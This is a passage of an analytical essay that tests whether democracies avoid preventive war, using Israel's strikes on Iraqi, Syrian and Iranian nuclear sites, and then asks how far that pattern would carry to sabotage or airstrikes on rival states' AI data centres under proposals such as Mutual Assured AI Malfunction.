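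### Whether a raid counts as a war

One defense of Schweller is that Israel's attacks on reactors were too small to count as wars. The Osirak raid killed at least eleven people. Quillette similarly distinguishes the strikes of 1981, 2007 and 2025 from the planned wars of 1956, 1982 and 2026.

Casualties are a poor measure of the risk a democracy was willing to take. In 2007 Israeli ministers voted for the raid although they feared a war with Syria, and the conflict stayed small because Assad chose not to respond. Levy argues that a limited strike can grow into a war if the target fights back, and that leaders presumably consider this before they attack. Schweller's premises about voters and costs should apply to accepting a risk of war as well as to war itself, though less strongly if the ministers thought war unlikely.

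The defence fails for the June 2025 campaign, however one classifies it. Israel planned a campaign rather than a single raid, and its ministers expected heavy fire on Israeli cities. More than 1,100 Iranians died, but that figure includes civilians, so battle deaths may not have reached 1,000. The 2026 war almost certainly passed that threshold, but its main aim was to replace Iran's government, and Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for wars whose primary cause is a shift in military power. The 2025 campaign is therefore the better counterexample, despite its lower death toll.

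### Whether secrecy explains the exceptions

Alfred Vagts, a historian of diplomacy, observed that the people who proposed preventive war and discussed it in secret councils had usually been aristocrats. George Kennan, the American diplomat, thought that the United States could not fight one because too many people in different branches of government would have to know. Silverstone's paper cites both, and their remarks suggest another way to defend the theory. In 1981, 2007 and 2025, Israeli voters knew nothing definite until the bombs had fallen, so they had no chance to object.

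Secrecy explains much about how Israel could act, because surprising the enemy also meant surprising the public. But an exception for secret attacks would greatly narrow Schweller's theory, since any democracy with an air force and a cabinet that can keep a secret could escape the restraint he described. Leaders also know that voters can still punish them afterwards. About nine in ten Jewish Israelis approved of the June 2025 attack on Iran once it had begun, so Netanyahu had little to fear from voters over it.

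Public debate did not reliably stop democracies from going to war. Israelis had weeks to discuss a joint attack on Iran before February 2026 and were about evenly divided over whether Israel should join one from the start. Americans debated invading Iraq for months, and Congress voted for war.

### Whether Israel is an exception

Schweller's figure for military spending suggests a third defence, that Israel's sense of danger makes it unlike other democracies. Dayan considered military operations in peacetime "a legitimate instrument" of policy in Israel's conflict with the Arab states, and E-International Relations argues that a constant feeling of vulnerability made leaders and the public more open to striking first. Begin's and Netanyahu's use of Holocaust memory fits this explanation.

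Israel's situation is unusual, but it is not the only exception to the theory that democracies avoid preventive war. The United States invaded Iraq though its existence was not in danger, and India came close to bombing Pakistan. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that past violence between two countries makes an attack more likely across all their cases, so Israel is an extreme example of a general tendency. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist whom Levy quotes, wrote that Americans support bold action "only in response to great anger or great fright". If that is right, fear can overcome restraint in any democracy, and the theory needs a threshold for how much fear that takes.

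Like Holocaust memory, a lasting sense of threat also cannot explain why Israel attacked in some years and refrained in others.

### 2010 to 2012: restraint without a vote by the public

The years when Israel did not strike are the best evidence for a modest version of Schweller's claim. Netanyahu could not get the majority of senior ministers he needed, partly because the security chiefs objected. An authoritarian ruler can also have cautious generals, but he can more easily dismiss or frighten them. Dagan could attack the prime minister's plan in public without fearing for his safety.

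Most Israelis opposed attacking without American support, but voters hardly figure in the participants' accounts of why the plans failed. This does not match Schweller's explanation that leaders would hold back because voters would refuse to make sacrifices to counter an uncertain danger.

The effects of American pressure are also hard to credit to Israeli democracy, because Washington could have put similar pressure on an undemocratic ally. Open debate in Israel did make it easier, though, for American officials to find Israelis who agreed with them.

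In June 2025 ministers still had to vote on the attack, but this time the chief of staff told them that the army could carry it out, and they approved it. Democratic institutions had given doubters a chance to stop the war in 2011, but too few officials had doubts once they expected the war to do Israel less harm.

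## How far the pattern carries to AI programs

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect governments to treat a rival's AI program much as Israel treated Osirak. They worry about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task and might let whoever controlled it dominate other states. Companies train the most advanced AI in data centres, warehouses full of specialised chips, and an air force can bomb them as easily as a reactor.

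In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in Time for an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the ban, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Readers argued about Osirak in the comments under a copy of his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One agreed that Israel had made the right decision but rejected the raid as a precedent because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. That is a fair objection to citing Osirak in support of Yudkowsky's plan, since Israel acted alone and the Security Council condemned the raid. Osirak is a closer precedent for what a state might do without an agreement.

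Another MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), suggests that the default scenario may be one in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI development. It cites as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's centrifuges, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

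The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps that a threatened state could take. It would first spy on the rival's AI program. Insiders or hackers would then covertly sabotage the training of the rival's AI, as Stuxnet had damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each side would hold back from seeking dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,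 or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of "mutual assured destruction".

They also cite older proposals for prevention, including Bertrand Russell's arguments for confronting the Soviet Union before it had a bomb and American thinking about attacking China's nuclear program. Both were aimed at another great power and neither led to an attack, while Israel struck much weaker states.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM directly with "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", though on the definitions used here those attacks were preventive. They used the comparison to answer *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had argued that nuclear deterrence works because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack and expects retaliation, and that MAIM has neither feature. Hendrycks and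 Khoja replied that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage itself stops the project.

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, argued that a government giving up its AI program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat of sabotage would still be useful if it pushed a rival towards less dangerous methods or forced it to spend money on protection.

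The Israeli record supports parts of both arguments. Begin announced in 1981 that Israel would destroy enemy nuclear programs, and Syria started building a reactor about twenty years later anyway. The threat did make nuclear work harder, since Iran had to dig Fordow into a mountain and Iraq turned to a slower method after losing its reactor. But Syria and Iraq also hid their work, which is a bad sign for a scheme that needs rivals to see each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid hardening data centres, agree on inspections and discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, but no enemy of Israel agreed to stay vulnerable in that way.

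Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if better security made AI projects resistant to hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. This is partly right, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage its rivals may find it harder to hold back in a crisis.

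### Conditions in the Israeli cases

The Israeli decisions suggest seven conditions that make a preventive strike more likely. Israel did not need all of them each time:

| Condition | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2010–2012 (no strike) | Iran, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few visible targets | One reactor | One reactor | Several sites, one nearly out of reach | Several sites, one out of Israel's reach |
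| Damage expected to last years | Ministers disagreed | Yes | Security chiefs doubted it | Yes, but Israel needed American help |
| A clear line about to be crossed | Reactor start-up | Reactor start-up | Disputed | Disputed |
| Weak ability to retaliate | Iraq was fighting Iran | No, ministers feared a war | No | Much weaker than before |
| A small group able to decide | Yes | Yes | Security chiefs and ministers resisted | Yes |
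| A public that believes the danger mortal | Public did not know of the plan | Public did not know of the plan | Most opposed acting without America | Most approved once it began |
| American consent | Not asked | Declined to bomb, did not stop Israel | Opposed | Knew, did not stop Israel |

A single target and a fixed deadline made the two reactor strikes easier, but Israel attacked Iran in 2025 without either. Each time Israel struck, ministers were willing to accept the likely consequences and Washington did not intervene beforehand. Neither was true from 2010 to 2012, when Israel considered striking Iran but did not.

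### Data centres in the 2026 war

Governments have now bombed data centres, though apparently not to slow anyone's AI development. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones "directly struck" two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain, Amazon said (AFP, *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War*, 2026). About a month later, an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Goldman, in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, counts at least five sites that Iran or the United States attacked, including one in Iran that American forces hit in response.

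Iran said it attacked Amazon because the company provides computing for American military intelligence. It also wanted to hurt the Gulf economies. It came closest to threatening an AI project as such on 3 April, when a Revolutionary Guards general published satellite images of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, plans to use. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), he threatened to attack it only if President Trump bombed Iran's power and desalination plants. Because this was a threat of retaliation, the war shows how vulnerable data centres are, but not that any state has yet tried to stop a rival from developing AI.

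Fires and the water used to put them out ruined equipment, and more than six months after the attacks the Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon gave up on recovering some customers' data in Bahrain and promised its next update there for early 2027. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* explains that transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace.

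Amazon's customers, however, could move to its data centres elsewhere. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing for more than a day, a short time compared with the repairs. An AI company with enough spare chips in other places could also resume work long before it rebuilt a bombed site.

### How many targets, and how long a delay

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. At the Wall Street Journal's estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, a site that size would cost about $47 billion. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two researchers at the US Naval War College, lists plans for much larger campuses, of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 in Montana, and warns that they would concentrate great economic and military value in a few fixed places. Hendrycks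 and Khoja add that such campuses are too big and hot to bury easily.

On the other hand, the Modern War Institute expects the world's data centres to use another 100 gigawatts by 2030, roughly doubling today's computing power. That implies about 100 gigawatts now, of which Colossus 2 would be about 1%, whereas Osirak was Iraq's only large reactor. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That may be more than an attacker needs to destroy, because most data centres cannot train the most advanced AI. But the number of targets would probably grow after the first attack. The Emirates are already considering spreading their planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country, much as Iran spread its centrifuges.

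Nobody has a reliable estimate of the delay. One way to judge it is by how quickly others could replace what the attacker destroyed. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If an attack wiped out the leading company's AI, something about as capable would probably be freely available within months. Destroying Osirak did far more to limit what Iraq had, because no other supplier was offering Iraq a replacement.

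The four-month figure may understate the delay. Open developers may learn from the companies ahead of them and would slow down if those companies stopped. A strike would also be meant to block a future AI, which might need far more chips than today's, so losing the largest sites could set a rival back more than four months. The strongest case for a long delay rests on the chip supply, which Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block for months or years. Taiwan produces a large share of advanced chips, and AI companies depend on outside suppliers much as Iraq depended on France for reactor fuel. To exploit this, a government would have to interfere with the world's chip supply or fight over Taiwan, and either would go far beyond a raid on one building.

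Even a short delay could matter a great deal if the leader was about to gain a permanent advantage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader would gain one, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state whose AI could do AI research by itself might make a lead of months permanent. They may be right, but no one has seen this happen, and much of the argument for a strike depends on it.

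### The line a rival would cross

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that line themselves, calling it an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would "clearly be warranted" at that point. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, objected that the recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years.

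The process resembles enriching uranium more than starting a reactor. AI systems that write code already do a large share of the engineering behind new AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that this may be an early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. A government would have to judge from outside how much of the work people still directed. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium, but measures of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong.

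Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise threshold, because rivals who are unsure where the line is will be careful. This is reasonable for deterrence, but it does not help ministers decide whether to bomb this month or next year. Barak and Israel's security chiefs disagreed about when to bomb even after studying the same program for years.

Begin acted before Osirak started up partly because bombing a running reactor would have spread radioactivity. Bombing a running data centre would not, and any urgency to strike an AI program would come from the fear that a finished superintelligence could defeat every later attack.

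### Nuclear rivals and American consent

Israel has only attacked countries that did not yet have the bomb, and it left Pakistan alone before and after its first nuclear test. The two countries leading in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also think an AI race could make a war over Taiwan more likely.

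A weaker state might be more tempted to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has little advanced AI, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor copy its rivals' work. That would reverse the Israeli pattern, since Israel was usually the stronger side in the air. The easiest targets for such a state would be American-owned sites abroad, such as those in the Gulf within 200 miles of Iran. The Modern War Institute notes that being inside the United States or China protects a data centre from all but the most aggressive attacks.

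The condition of American consent does not carry over well. Obama's officials could hold Israel back because it depended on American weapons and diplomacy. No ally has that kind of influence over the United States, let alone over China. An American ally that wanted to attack Chinese data centres would need Washington more than Israel did, but it could hardly expect American help against a program that Washington supported. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

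Some researchers would rather reduce the motive for an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them. It concludes that this would be difficult if rivals were sure of American intentions but could work well if they were uncertain. The Israeli cases suggest that such promises have a limited effect on a frightened government, since Begin received reassurances from France and America and bombed Osirak anyway. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making America's AI industry more resilient, whatever path the technology takes, which would leave a rival with less to gain from attacking.

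### Companies, voters and secret evidence

Iraq, Syria and Iran owned the plants that Israel bombed. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that private companies make the key decisions about AI in the United States. A threat meant to restrain Washington therefore has to change the behaviour of firms that the government does not own. Private ownership also makes a strike harder to defend in public, because the same data centre can serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and some of its customers may live in the attacker's country.

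A very small group could decide to attack an AI program, especially through covert sabotage. In February 2026 Trump overruled his vice-president and top general to attack Iran. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections. Israeli security chiefs had years of experience with Iran's program when they resisted Netanyahu in 2010 and 2011, but a government considering a strike on an AI program might have few officials able to challenge a frightening forecast.

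Few voters are likely to see a rival's AI as a mortal danger yet, the way Israelis see an Iranian bomb. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, too distant and uncertain a prospect to cause much alarm. Rendall and colleagues expect even policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. But Israeli governments struck without consulting the public, and most Jewish Israelis supported the 2025 and 2026 attacks once they had begun. Americans might rally too, at least at first. Israelis already knew Iran as an enemy, however, and voters elsewhere might be less forgiving if a strike over an unfamiliar danger brought missiles or cyberattacks on their own cities.

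Election timing could influence a strike on an AI program more easily than it influenced the raid on Osirak. The reactor's start-up date limited Begin's choices, and critics could compare it with the election date. Without such a date, a leader could claim shortly before an election that the decisive moment had arrived, or put off a necessary attack until afterward. In October 2026 Trump reportedly stopped Netanyahu from attacking Iran partly because of the American midterms.

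Voters would also find it harder to check the evidence. Inspectors tested parts of Israel's claims about Iraq, Iran and Syria, although they took until 2011 to conclude that the Syrian building was very likely a reactor. In an AI case, the government would rely on secret intelligence about a rival's software and research methods. A strike might destroy the computers that held the proof, and if no superintelligence appeared afterwards, that would not show that one had been close. Hendrycks and Khoja want data centres inspected for the sake of stability, and the inspections would also give voters some independent evidence.

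*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) examines which conditions would create pressure for a preventive attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises the paper in *Import AI 430* (2025) and emphasises that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees an awkward choice for anyone who advises governments. Explaining how much AI could change the world might make leaders readier to attack, while saying little would leave them unprepared. Israel's security chiefs faced a version of this problem with Iran, and they dealt with it by telling ministers both how serious the threat was and how briefly a strike would delay the nuclear program. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how long a strike would delay an AI program.
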